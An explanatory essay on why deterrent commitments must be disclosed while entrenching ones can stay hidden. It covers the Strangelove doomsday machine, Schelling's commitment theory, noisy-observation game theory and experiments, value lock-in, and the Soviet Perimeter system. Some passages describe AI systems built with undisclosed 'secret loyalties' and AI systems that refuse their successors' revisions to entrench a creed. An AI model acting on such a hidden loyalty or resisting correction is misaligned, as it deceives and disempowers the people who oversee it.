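# Why deterrent commitments must be revealed and entrenching commitments can stay hidden

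## Two kinds of binding commitment

A threat can prevent an attack only if the attacker knows about it. The best-known statement of this point is in Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). After a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, the Soviet ambassador tells the American president about the doomsday machine, a device that will destroy all human and animal life on earth. It goes off automatically if the Soviet Union is attacked or if anyone tries to disarm it.

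The president calls this madness, but Dr. Strangelove, his director of weapons research, sees the logic. He explains that deterrence means producing "the fear to attack" in the enemy's mind, and that a machine that rules out human meddling makes the threat completely believable. But he tells the ambassador that the "whole point" of the machine is lost if its owners keep it a secret, and asks why they did not tell the world. The ambassador answers that the Premier, who loves surprises, meant to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday.

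Strangelove complains only that a secret doomsday machine cannot prevent an attack, which was its owners' sole reason for building it. The machine will still go off as reliably as one that everybody has heard of, so until Monday the Soviets carry the whole risk and get no protection. Lindley (2009), in *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, a teaching guide to the film, draws from Strangelove's line the general rule that deterrence works only if the threat reaches the adversary, because a threat that nobody has made creates no fear.

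Kubrick's doomsday machine was modelled on one that Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. Kahn supposed that for about $10 billion the United States might build a device able to kill all human life and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. The device would fire if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. In a variant meant to deter lesser offences too, the United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union and tell the Soviets that any violation would blow up the world. The Russians in Kubrick's film put off their announcement until Monday. Kahn expected the Soviets to build their own machine and both sides to race to publish their codes first, each code presumably opening with a ban on the other side's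 machine. He opposed building such a machine because a failure would kill too many people and kill them too automatically.

Strangelove's line still turns up in writing about real weapons. In 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation used it as the title of a post about Perimeter, a retaliation system that the Soviet Union built but did not announce. The line is sound as a rule about deterrence, but it does not apply to every arrangement that acts automatically, and the oldest story about self-binding shows why.

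### Commitments that carry themselves out

A commitment here means a step that removes or penalises some of one's own later options, and so fixes a future choice in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea central to the study of conflict. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he called the essence of such tactics a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Most people usually do better with more options, more money and earlier rewards. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster asks when this is not so. He argues that people bind themselves to protect against passion, changes in their preferences, and inconsistency over time.

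People can bind themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or avoiding learning that it exists. Schelling's house buyer uses a penalty when he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. He can still pay more, but he no longer has any reason to. Seneca praised Julius Caesar for choosing to remain ignorant. After winning the civil war, Caesar burned the letters that his enemies, and men who had stayed neutral, had written to Pompey, so that he would never be angered by what they said.

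Ulysses removes his option of going to the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. His ship has to pass them, and he wants to hear the song and survive. On Circe's advice, he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He also orders them to add more rope if he begs to be untied. When the song begins, he strains to get free, and the crew tie him with more rope.

Ulysses does not need the Sirens to know about the ropes, because he is not trying to influence the Sirens. The ropes will keep him at the mast until the ship has passed, whether or not the Sirens or anyone else knows his plan.

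The arrangement is also self-enforcing, meaning that a mechanism, or agents already in place, will carry out the commitment without a new decision by the person who made it. Ulysses has both a mechanism, the ropes, and agents, the men with wax in their ears. They ensure that nobody acts on any new decision he makes, because that decision would be wrong.

Like Ulysses's arrangement, the doomsday machine is self-enforcing, and more thoroughly so because there is no crew that could take pity on its owner. Automatic execution therefore cannot explain why the machine must be public to work when publicity is irrelevant to Ulysses.

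### Whose behaviour, and must they know?

The two kinds of commitment differ in whose behaviour they are meant to change and in whether that party must know of the commitment for that change to happen.

A deterrent commitment is a commitment to respond harmfully to another party's act, made to prevent that act. It is meant to change the other party's behaviour, so that party must know about it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example of the Greek general Xenophon, who faced an attack and placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine. They could not retreat, so anyone who attacked would have to fight them. If the enemy had not known about the ravine, it might well have attacked, expecting the Greeks to give way. The Greeks would still have been trapped and would still have fought, so they would have given up their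 retreat for nothing. Schelling had already made the same point about his house buyer, whose commitment is "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it.

An entrenching commitment makes a value, a rule or a holder of power hard or impossible for later people to change. It is aimed at successors, or at the people and machines that will do their work, and it can hold whether or not they know of it. Suppose the founder of a religious order hands its money and archives to AI systems built to preserve its creed, and gives no later abbot the power to alter the systems. If an abbot tries to revise the creed fifty years later, the systems will refuse to fund the revision, whether or not he knew about them. Outsiders don't need to know about the systems either.

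Ulysses's commitment is closer to the founder's than to Xenophon's because its result, like that of the founder's, does not depend on what an opponent believes. But Ulysses binds his own later self, and only until the ship is past the island, while the founder binds other people indefinitely.

Elster's *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) discusses a related distinction between strategic and nonstrategic precommitment. Whether others must know about a commitment is still worth asking separately, because one device may both entrench and deter. If the founder's AI systems also controlled weapons and would use them on anyone who attacked the order, they would entrench the creed and deter attackers. The founder would then want the world to know about the weapons, but could stay silent about the creed.

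### Lock-in and the long reflection

Entrenchment in one religious order is a local matter, but writers on the long-term future worry about the same thing happening to a whole civilisation, which they call lock-in. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), an important feature of humanity's long-term future locks in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes still have more than a trivial probability.

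The form that concerns them most is global value lock-in. It occurs when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than they might have ended up with before, and are very unlikely to adopt any value from outside that set. Lock-in need not be permanent, but it must last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in differently in *The Precipice* (2020), as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording because it does not specify who is unable to make the change. If somebody builds an AI system to dislike certain changes, for example, it is unclear whether the system is unable to make them or merely unwilling. Their own definition avoids this problem, but they acknowledge that it does not distinguish a rash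 decision to fix today's best guess for ever from the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument.

The uncertainty in the definition is that of an imaginary observer who has watched the histories of millions of civilisations like ours and is far better informed than anyone alive, so it doesn't depend on what the public believes. A lock-in can therefore happen without the people living through it noticing, and they may go on arguing in good faith about a future that is already largely settled. They may also have trouble dating it, because a dominant group could begin with enough stability for a few decades and add to it over generations, so there might be no sharp moment when its values became fixed.

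Lock-in can happen without anyone making a commitment. Human extinction would count, and so would colonists scattering into space in a way that made global coordination permanently infeasible. Entrenching commitments are one way to cause lock-in, but they have mostly failed so far. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that such AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to it, but they claim much less about whether anyone will do this.

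Many people besides tyrants might want to make an entrenching commitment, so calling a commitment entrenching is not in itself an objection to it. Some authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence over the future, but a libertarian group might also want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom, and many groups would agree to a permanent ban on weapons that could bring down civilisation. Even people who are very unsure what the future should look like might want to protect the conditions that let later generations work it out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could plausibly be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

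The long reflection, which Ord discusses in *The Precipice*, is a proposal that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then deliberate, for as long as it needs, about its values and what to do with the universe before taking irreversible steps. Its supporters would want to know whether anyone has already entrenched their own values, because humanity could not then settle those questions by deliberating.

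The maker of a deterrent commitment has a strong reason to reveal it, since a hidden one would burden its maker without providing any protection. The maker of an entrenching commitment often has a reason to keep it quiet, at least while opponents could still undo it if they found out. An AI system has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately given it an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. Such a loyalty would be an entrenching commitment of this kind.

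This is a tendency, with exceptions on both sides. Some military capabilities help deter an enemy only while the enemy does not know how they work, so their owner cannot fully reveal them without weakening them. Some entrenchment has to be open, at least among the parties to it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine rivals who jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them and then give those systems military power. No rival would sensibly agree to that without first checking what the systems would do.

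The tendency is still strong enough to matter to a state, inspector, auditor or member of the public who has no access of their own to the system. These outside observers will usually hear about deterrents, because the owners want them to, but they may hear nothing about entrenchment until it is too late to object. Which self-enforcing commitments can they expect to detect, and how?

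## How a threat works through the other side's beliefs

Suppose a state is deciding whether to attack another. Let b be its gain from the attack, c its loss if the victim retaliated, and p the probability it assigns to retaliation. It attacks if b is greater than its expected loss, p times c. Since p is the attacker's belief, the true chance of retaliation affects the decision only to the extent that the attacker has learned of it.

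Suppose b is 10 and c is 100. The attacker will then go ahead whenever it believes the chance of retaliation is below b/c, or one in ten.

Suppose a defender has nuclear weapons but has made no commitment to use them. The attacker knows that retaliation cannot undo an attack. In *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of extracts from Kahn's books, Wohlstetter (2010) quotes Kahn's argument that a president whose anger had cooled might see less sense in revenge than in saving what was left. Kahn thought p would stay above zero, because an enemy could never rule out that the defender would use the weapons by accident, irresponsibly or in desperation. If the attacker puts p at 0.05, its expected loss is 5 and its gain is 10, so it attacks.

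If the defender secretly builds a machine that makes retaliation certain, the attacker still puts p at 0.05, so it still attacks, and the machine fires. If the attacker had known about the machine and put p at 0.9, allowing for some doubt about whether the machine works, its expected loss would have been 90 and it would not have attacked.

Suppose the defender loses 40 if it is attacked and another 30 if it retaliates, perhaps because the attacker strikes again. Suppose also that an uncommitted defender actually retaliates one time in twenty.

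| Defender's position | Attacker's p | Attacker's expected loss | Does it attack? | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0.05 | 5 | Yes | 41.5 |
| Secret commitment | 0.05 | 5 | Yes | 70 |
| Commitment the attacker believes in | 0.9 | 90 | No | 0 |

The secret commitment is the worst of the three for the defender, which suffers the attack and then has to retaliate when it would rather not. The attacker also does badly, since it gains 10 and loses 100, and would have preferred a warning. This comparison depends on retaliation leaving the defender worse off. A defender that would have retaliated anyway loses little by committing in secret, but it gains no protection either.

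Few real attackers are wholly ignorant of a commitment or wholly convinced of it. Let q be the probability the attacker assigns to the defender having committed itself. Suppose that a committed defender always retaliates and an uncommitted one retaliates with probability 0.05. Then p = q + 0.05(1 − q). For p to reach one in ten, q need only be just over 5 per cent. If the attacker stood to gain 50 instead of 10, q would have to be about 47 per cent. The worse the retaliation is compared with the prize, the less the attacker has to believe in it. Kahn went further, thinking that nations, unlike criminals, "may be better deterred by a small risk of utter destruction" than by the certainty of lesser damage.

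A rumour can therefore sometimes deter an attacker, and a defender who has announced nothing may still get some protection from the attacker's suspicions. But a defender who relies on suspicion leaves the attacker to guess p. How much an attacker should infer from silence is a separate problem.

### Schelling's conditions and Kahn's criteria

According to Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), as summarised in Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), a commitment brings a strategic advantage only if it is irreversible and its maker communicates it reliably to the rival. The house buyer's bet therefore fails if the seller never hears of it. It also fails if the buyer can call it off, because the seller will then wait for him to do so.

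Both conditions affect p, the attacker's estimate of how likely retaliation is. Irreversibility makes retaliation likely, and communication leads the attacker to believe that it is. A defender who could create that belief without an irreversible commitment would deter just as well and could still back out, so defenders have a reason to bluff. An attacker who understands this will discount a mere announcement, so the defender has to show that it cannot back out. Bluffing is also why imperfect communication causes trouble for the game theorists.

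Kahn listed more criteria because he was thinking about weapons that somebody would have to own for years. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. A frightening deterrent has a large c. Inexorable and persuasive correspond closely to Schelling's two conditions, since an inexorable response will come whatever anyone wants at the time, and a persuasive one is expected by the enemy. The other three criteria do not enter the attacker's calculation. They concern the expense and risk to the deterrent's owner, both in the years when nobody attacks and if deterrence fails.

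The doomsday machine does very well on the criteria that affect the attacker. Kahn granted that it maximised the probability that deterrence would work and, coding errors aside, called it the "ideal" Type I deterrent, meaning one that deters a direct attack on the United States. But it fails on control, and Kahn thought it would still fail without the computer, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the whole world.

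Making a threat inexorable conflicts with keeping it controllable, because every means the owner keeps of stopping the response gives the attacker a reason to lower p. People are also reluctant to give up control. Kahn reported that when he offered a choice between an invulnerable system with a one per cent risk of accidental war and one that was safe from accident but open to a clever attack, most people took the second. A defender may therefore settle for a threat that is somewhat less than automatic, and it then needs the attacker to have an accurate idea of how automatic the threat still is.

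### Bagwell's problem

In *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), the economist Kyle Bagwell concluded that the first mover loses the advantage of moving first if the other side observes its choice with even slight noise.

In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg showed that a firm with one rival can raise its profit by committing to a large output before the rival chooses, because the rival then does best to produce less. Economists call the first mover the leader and the other player the follower. In deterrence, the defender is the leader and the potential attacker is the follower.

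Huck and Müller used a small game of this kind. The leader either commits or does not, and the follower either gives way or stands firm. The table shows their payoffs in Deutsche marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader does not commit | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower can see the leader's choice, it gives way when the leader commits, because it gets 2.40 that way instead of 0.80. When the leader does not commit, the follower stands firm, because it gets 4.80 instead of 3.20. The leader therefore commits, since committing earns it 4.80 rather than 3.20. As with the secret doomsday machine, but on a smaller scale, the commitment backfires if the follower plays as if the leader had not made it. The leader then gets only 1.60, half of what it would have earned without committing.

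The table also shows that committing costs the leader 1.60 whatever the follower does. The leader pays this to influence the follower. If the follower's reply did not depend on the leader's choice, the leader would do better not to commit.

Bagwell's argument depends on that saving. Suppose the follower sees a signal that is right 99 times in 100, and both players are certain that the leader will commit. If the signal shows no commitment, the follower assumes it is an error and gives way anyway. The leader can therefore skip the commitment and earn 6.40 instead of 4.80. This leaves the leader no reason to commit, so the players' certainty that it will commit cannot be correct.

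A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a pure strategy, a player chooses one action for each situation and never randomizes. When the signal is noisy, there is only one equilibrium in pure strategies: the leader does not commit, and the follower ignores the signal and stands firm. This holds however small the noise is, provided that any signal can follow any action.

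The same argument applies to deterrence. If an attacker is so sure the defender has built an expensive retaliation system that it would dismiss a spy's report to the contrary, the defender might save the money and not build it. A clever attacker foresees this, stops believing in the system, and dismisses reports that it does exist. The defender is in trouble because it cannot prove it is being honest when lying would save it money.

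### Keeping the follower attentive

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium that comes close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

In Huck and Müller's version, the signal is wrong with probability ε, and the leader commits with probability 1 − ε. The follower always gives way after a signal of commitment. After a signal of no commitment, it gives way with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) and otherwise stands firm.

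With an error rate of 1 per cent, the leader commits 99 times in 100. A signal of no commitment is then as likely to be a mistake about a committed leader as a true report of an uncommitted one. At these odds the follower earns the same on average from either reply, so it is willing to choose at random after that signal, and it stands firm slightly more than half the time. This penalises the leader just enough to make it indifferent between committing and not. The leader earns about 4.78 on average, compared with 4.80 under perfect observation, and still earns 4.60 at an error rate of 10 per cent.

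The arrangement works because there is a small chance that the leader has not committed, which gives the follower a reason to take the signal seriously. In Bagwell's model, the follower ignores the signal because it already knows what the leader has done.

There is also a second mixed equilibrium, in which the leader hardly ever commits, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine what players will do. Van Damme and Hurkens built a theory for choosing among equilibria, and it selects the one that favours the leader. By contrast, Oechssler and Schlag (2000) studied how play might evolve if players learned or imitated instead of reasoning their way to an equilibrium, and almost all the processes they considered ended without commitment (surveyed in Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014, *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*). For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and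 Ritzberger (1996) showed in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, unless the payoffs coincide in special ways, equilibria with small noise approximate at least one of the outcomes possible without noise.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think the difficulty is unlikely to arise outside theory. It requires a follower who is certain, before looking, of what the leader has done. Real players are unsure of each other's preferences, beliefs and rationality, so they can learn from a signal, and a leader who knows this has a reason to influence what they see. In support, they cite Maggi's (1999) result that if the leader has private information that affects its choice, the follower can no longer deduce that choice in advance, and commitment can regain its value even in pure strategies. Their view seems right for deterrence, where a government is seldom certain how its enemy's leaders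 weigh cost, prestige and the risk of accidents.

### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested the rival predictions at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. Their 120 subjects were economics undergraduates. Each of the three treatments had 20 leaders and 20 followers, and the probability that the signal was wrong was 0, 1 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment. Everyone played five rounds in the same role, never met the same opponent twice, and learned the true result after each round.

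In the two noisy treatments, the leader wrote a decision on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope, then drew a chip from an urn of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true decision or the opposite on the outside. The follower saw only the outside of the sealed envelope before replying and could open it afterwards.

The number of leaders out of 20 who committed was as follows.

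| Round | No errors | 1 per cent errors | 10 per cent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

Commitment grew in both noisy columns, though it would have died out if Bagwell's pure equilibrium described real behaviour. When there was enough noise to notice, it discouraged leaders from committing at first, but they committed more often as they gained experience. Oddly, commitment fell in the column without errors. Huck and Müller attribute this mainly to boredom, because the subjects had understood the game by the second round and some seemed to try something else just for a change.

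Because results in the 10 per cent treatment had not settled after five rounds, Huck and Müller ran a ten-round session with the same error rate and 22 new subjects. Only 3 of the 11 leaders committed in the first round. The other eight all switched to committing in the second, although four of them had just earned the maximum of 6.40 without committing. The number of leaders who committed fell to 6 in the third round, then rose, and was 9 in each of the last three. The same two people did not commit in those last three rounds, and they told the experimenters that committing felt riskier because it exposed them to the payoff of 1.60.

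The followers' behaviour explains the leaders'. In the noisy games, followers received a signal of commitment 212 times and stood firm in only 16 of those cases, or 7.5 per cent. When they could see a commitment perfectly, they stood firm 10.4 per cent of the time. Followers treated the noisy signal as true, and leaders learned that they gained by committing.

The experiment is good evidence against the prediction that commitment collapses, but weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium. The leaders' choices in the final rounds fitted that equilibrium, but signals of no commitment had become so rare by then that Huck and Müller could hardly test whether followers responded to them with the predicted probabilities. Subjects in the first 10 per cent treatment also met less noise than intended, since only five signals in 100 were wrong. The longer session came closer to its nominal rate, with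 ten wrong signals out of 110, and most leaders ended up committing there too. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

The most important difference between students playing for a few marks and governments facing nuclear war is practice. These followers learned to trust the signal over several rounds with full feedback. In the first round with 10 per cent noise, before anyone had learned from playing, most leaders did not commit. A state facing a threat of massive retaliation gets no practice rounds, so first-round play may be the better guide to how states would behave.

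### When looking costs something

An attacker may also be able to learn the truth only by paying for spies, satellites or analysts' time. Várdy (2004) studied games in which the follower learns the leader's choice for certain if it pays a fee and learns nothing otherwise. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, he found that commitment has no value in any pure-strategy equilibrium, however small the fee. Much as in Bagwell's argument, a follower who already knows what the leader has done will not pay to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to accept the burden of committing. If the fee is low enough, a mixed equilibrium again restores the full value of commitment.

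In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) found a setting where no mixed equilibrium preserves the advantage of going first. In what they call a contest, two pressure groups spend money to win a piece of legislation. The second group can pay to find out how much the first has spent, but nobody knows how effective the spending was until the legislature votes. The first group would like to be a little unpredictable, so that its rival has a reason to look. But whatever it expects its rival to do, a single level of spending is most profitable, so it chooses that level. The rival can then work out the amount without paying to see it, and the first group's advantage disappears entirely.

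The opposite happens in their tournament, where the second player can pay to see the first player's result, which depends on both effort and luck. A long jumper who knows exactly how hard her rival tried may still want to know how far he jumped. She will pay a small fee to find out, and because her rival expects this, he keeps the whole value of his commitment.

The same distinction seems to apply to weapons. An attacker that is already sure its enemy has built a missile learns little from a photograph of the factory. It learns more from a test flight, because the test could have failed. A defender therefore has a reason to demonstrate that a system works as well as announce that it exists.

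*The Fragility of Commitment*, a 2013 article by Morgan and Várdy, extends the negative result to many standard models of competition between firms. With a small cost of looking, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could see nothing. The article also shows that this result depends on full rationality, and that commitment recovers its value if players make mistakes but still tend towards the better choice. This fits Morgan and Várdy's 2004 experiment. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders in that experiment kept the benefit of commitment when the cost of looking was small and lost it when the cost was large.

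### How good the communication has to be

A commitment can therefore work without perfect communication, but how much error is tolerable depends on the stakes. If followers take signals at face value, as most did in Berlin, Huck and Müller's payoffs imply that committing is worthwhile as long as the signal is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Committing costs the leader 1.60, and the leader gains 3.20 if the follower gives way, so the commitment has to raise the chance of giving way by more than 50 percentage points. With 10 per cent errors, the leader expects 4.48 from committing and 3.52 from not committing.

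Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyze a game in which the message either arrives intact or does not arrive. If the leader commits, it earns 7 when the follower gives way and 4 when the follower stands firm. If it does not commit, it earns 10 and 6 respectively. A follower that sees the leader's choice gives way only to a commitment, and one that does not see it acts on what it expects. When the chance of being seen is 2/3 or less, the leader does not commit. At 3/4 or more it does, because it is too unlikely to go unseen and earn 10 without committing. Between these values it commits two times out of three. The thresholds depend on the chosen payoffs, but in similar games with many possible moves, the value of commitment also rises steadily as the follower becomes more likely to see the leader's choice.

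A threat to respond every time is much easier to communicate than a threat to respond only some of the time, such as by patrolling a border on randomly chosen nights. An opponent can learn how often the defender patrols only by watching for a while. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that in a class of two-action games where the best commitment is random in this way, the side making the commitment gets its full payoff only if the other side can observe it without limit. This happens when the best frequency is the lowest that will still make the other side give way, so that the other side's behaviour changes abruptly just below it. An opponent who watches for a limited number of nights will often underestimate the frequency, so a sensible defender patrols more often than the minimum.

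In the attacker's calculation at the start of this section, the defender has communicated well enough once p exceeds b divided by c. A credible hint is enough when the prize is small and the retaliation devastating, but the defender has to be far more convincing when the prize is large, as it might be for a state that expects to lose a war unless it strikes first. The attacker needs to believe that it will suffer and have a rough idea of how much. It doesn't need to know how the mechanism is designed, so the defender can keep the design secret if disclosing it would damage the deterrent.

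The defender also cannot count on the attacker to discover the commitment. Take again the attacker with a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, and suppose it believes there is a 4 per cent chance that a retaliation machine exists. Attacking without looking is worth 1.2 to it on average. Finding out first, and attacking only if there was no machine, would be worth 4.8, so the information is worth up to 3.6. But if the attacker has never considered that such a machine might exist, it will see no reason to investigate, and the machine will stay hidden from it. A defender who wants protection therefore has to tell the attacker about the commitment and make it easy to check, and third parties can then usually learn of it easily too.

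## Perimeter, the retaliation system the Soviet Union kept secret

On 13 November 1984, a Soviet missile was launched from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. About forty minutes later, another left an underground silo in Kazakhstan and headed for a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches and saw nothing unusual. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) recounts that military analysts understood what they had seen only after the Berlin Wall fell.

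The Soviet Union built Perimeter to order a nuclear strike after an enemy had killed the people with the authority to order one. In the system's first operational test, a missile from Kapustin Yar carried a radio transmitter, and its signal launched another missile in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union put Perimeter on combat duty in 1985 without announcing it.

The Americans missed the point of the test because they already knew both types of missile, the SS-20 and the SS-18. The radio link between them was new, but the Americans could not tell from the flight paths alone where the SS-18's launch order had come from. The test's success could not impress them, because an enemy has to know what a test is for to be impressed by it.

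### The system that Blair described

Bruce Blair, who published the first details, had been a launch-control officer for American Minuteman missiles before becoming a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a *New York Times* article, Blair (1993) used the 1984 test to explain how the system would work in a war.

In a crisis, the general staff, the highest Soviet military body, would probably start the sequence by sending a "fail deadly" message from its underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker about 40 miles to the south. The message contains part of the unlock codes, which the general staff otherwise withholds so that lower ranks cannot launch missiles without permission. After receiving it, the bunker can issue a launch order without further communication from the general staff.

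Electronic devices then monitor whether the bunker has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby. Either event alone could mislead, because a broken cable can cut off a bunker in peacetime, and the general staff can still decide for itself after an explosion that leaves the lines intact. If the devices detect both, the apparatus composes a launch order with unlock codes and transmits it through a buried low-frequency antenna to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away.

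At those sites, communications rockets in silos or on mobile launchers record the order and launch automatically. They fly for about 30 minutes over the missile fields of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, transmitting the order to the nuclear missiles below. Those missiles, including the ones on trucks, then launch without help from their crews. The system could launch thousands of warheads while bypassing every weapons commander in the field.

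Blair found that after the general staff had sent its message, the only people the system still needed were a small team in the radio bunker, who had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". He did not say what those procedures were or whether the team could refuse to perform them.

Perimeter therefore differs from Kubrick's doomsday machine in that somebody has to switch it on. Its owners can leave it off in peacetime, when a false alarm is the greater danger, and arm it when they fear an attack. Once armed, the system as Blair describes it is self-enforcing and meant to work even if its owners are dead.

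### How much of it was automatic?

Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, regards Perimeter as a communication system that uses rockets to carry launch orders to the silos if an attack has destroyed the land lines. He rejects the idea that it responds automatically. "Dead Hand" is the usual nickname for Perimeter, but Podvig uses it for a fully automatic system that he believes the Soviet Union never built.

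*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that Podvig edited, explains how the confusion could have arisen. Under the original plan, the supreme commander could switch Perimeter on at the first signs of a nuclear attack. The command rockets would then launch automatically unless Perimeter's command station received an order to stop within a certain time. Retaliation would follow even if the leaders died, but they could cancel it if the warning proved false.

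The planners later rejected this arrangement because they might be unable to stop the countdown once it had begun. According to the chapter, the Soviet Union by all indications never deployed Perimeter in that form, and a person at the central command centre or a reserve one has to order the rocket launch. That person can do so only if the supreme commander has given advance authorisation, the equipment confirms that contact with him is lost, and detectors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.

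Blair and the chapter describe mostly the same machinery, including rockets that broadcast orders over the missile fields and silo missiles that could launch without their crews. They disagree about the role of a few people in a bunker, who carry out procedures according to Blair but give the order according to the chapter.

Most later writers have taken a position between the two or closer to Podvig's. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a book on the end of the arms race, found that the Soviet leaders had second thoughts about a fully automatic system. According to his *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, they instead built a semi-automatic one, which left the decision to three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground.

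*Wired* editor Nicholas Thompson published an article on Perimeter in the magazine in September 2009. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) summarised his findings. Once officials had turned the system on, it would search for a nuclear explosion with seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors. If it detected one, it would try to contact political and military leaders, and if it could not reach them, it would determine that it was time to retaliate. But it was not totally automatic. According to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Thompson's sources said that one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button had the final authority.

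The evidence on the other side comes mainly from interviews with former Soviet officials, which the American government had declassified by 2009. Smith thought the interviews raised the possibility that Perimeter needed no human approval, but the officials' accounts are inconsistent. Some doubted that the system was reliable, and some questioned whether the Soviet Union had ever fully deployed it.

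These accounts are less independent than their number suggests. Blair relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. Podvig's contributors acknowledged that almost no information was available about Russian command and control. They relied on a few open publications, chiefly Blair's 1995 book, and on work by Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces.

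Yarynich helped build Perimeter. According to Hoffman's obituary of him in West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich spent ten days in November 1983 in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals, trying to send a radio signal out through the mountain from a command post under construction. He succeeded, and the next year his superiors assigned him to perfect Perimeter, which was then in trouble. In the early 1990s he cautiously gave Blair key details of the system. He also talked at length to Thompson and was one of Hoffman's sources.

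Blair, Podvig's contributors, Thompson and Hoffman may therefore agree partly because they are repeating the same well-informed man. Hoffman also had written evidence. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, he drew largely on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member who took part in the arms debates and kept meticulous technical notes.

The best evidence on whether Perimeter was fully automated is an internal paper from 1985, the year the system went on combat duty. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, wrote the paper on ways to make the strategic forces more effective. He complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the top command would activate in a crisis, had not received adequate attention. A man in his position would hardly have asked for such a system if he had thought that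 the Soviet Union already had one.

Belyakov's paper does not rule out a later change to the system, and his colleagues may conceivably have withheld information from him. But the paper is consistent with Hoffman's and Podvig's accounts, and it does not depend on anyone's memory. Most likely, the Soviet Union considered full automation, decided against it, and built a system in which a few officers still had to act.

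### "With a notification to the adversary"

Belyakov added in brackets that the proposed system should come "with a notification to the adversary". So at least one senior official in the Soviet government, which was keeping Perimeter secret, had reached the same conclusion as Dr. Strangelove.

His wording leaves unclear whether he wanted to tell the Americans about the system in advance or only when the top command activated it in a crisis. A government that waited for a crisis could keep the system secret for years and reveal it when it mattered most. But the adversary would first hear of it from a frightened opponent with strong reason to bluff, and would have no time to check the claim.

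The Americans would probably have needed to be told about Perimeter in any case. Blair's research, which Podvig's contributors cite, indicates that the few times the Soviet Union took steps to put its nuclear forces on high alert, the steps were limited and American intelligence did not notice them. Switching on a radio bunker would presumably have been harder to detect than moving missiles or bombers.

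Yarynich was blunter than Belyakov. He once told Hoffman that it was "utter stupidity" to keep the Dead Hand secret, and his reason was the same as Strangelove's.

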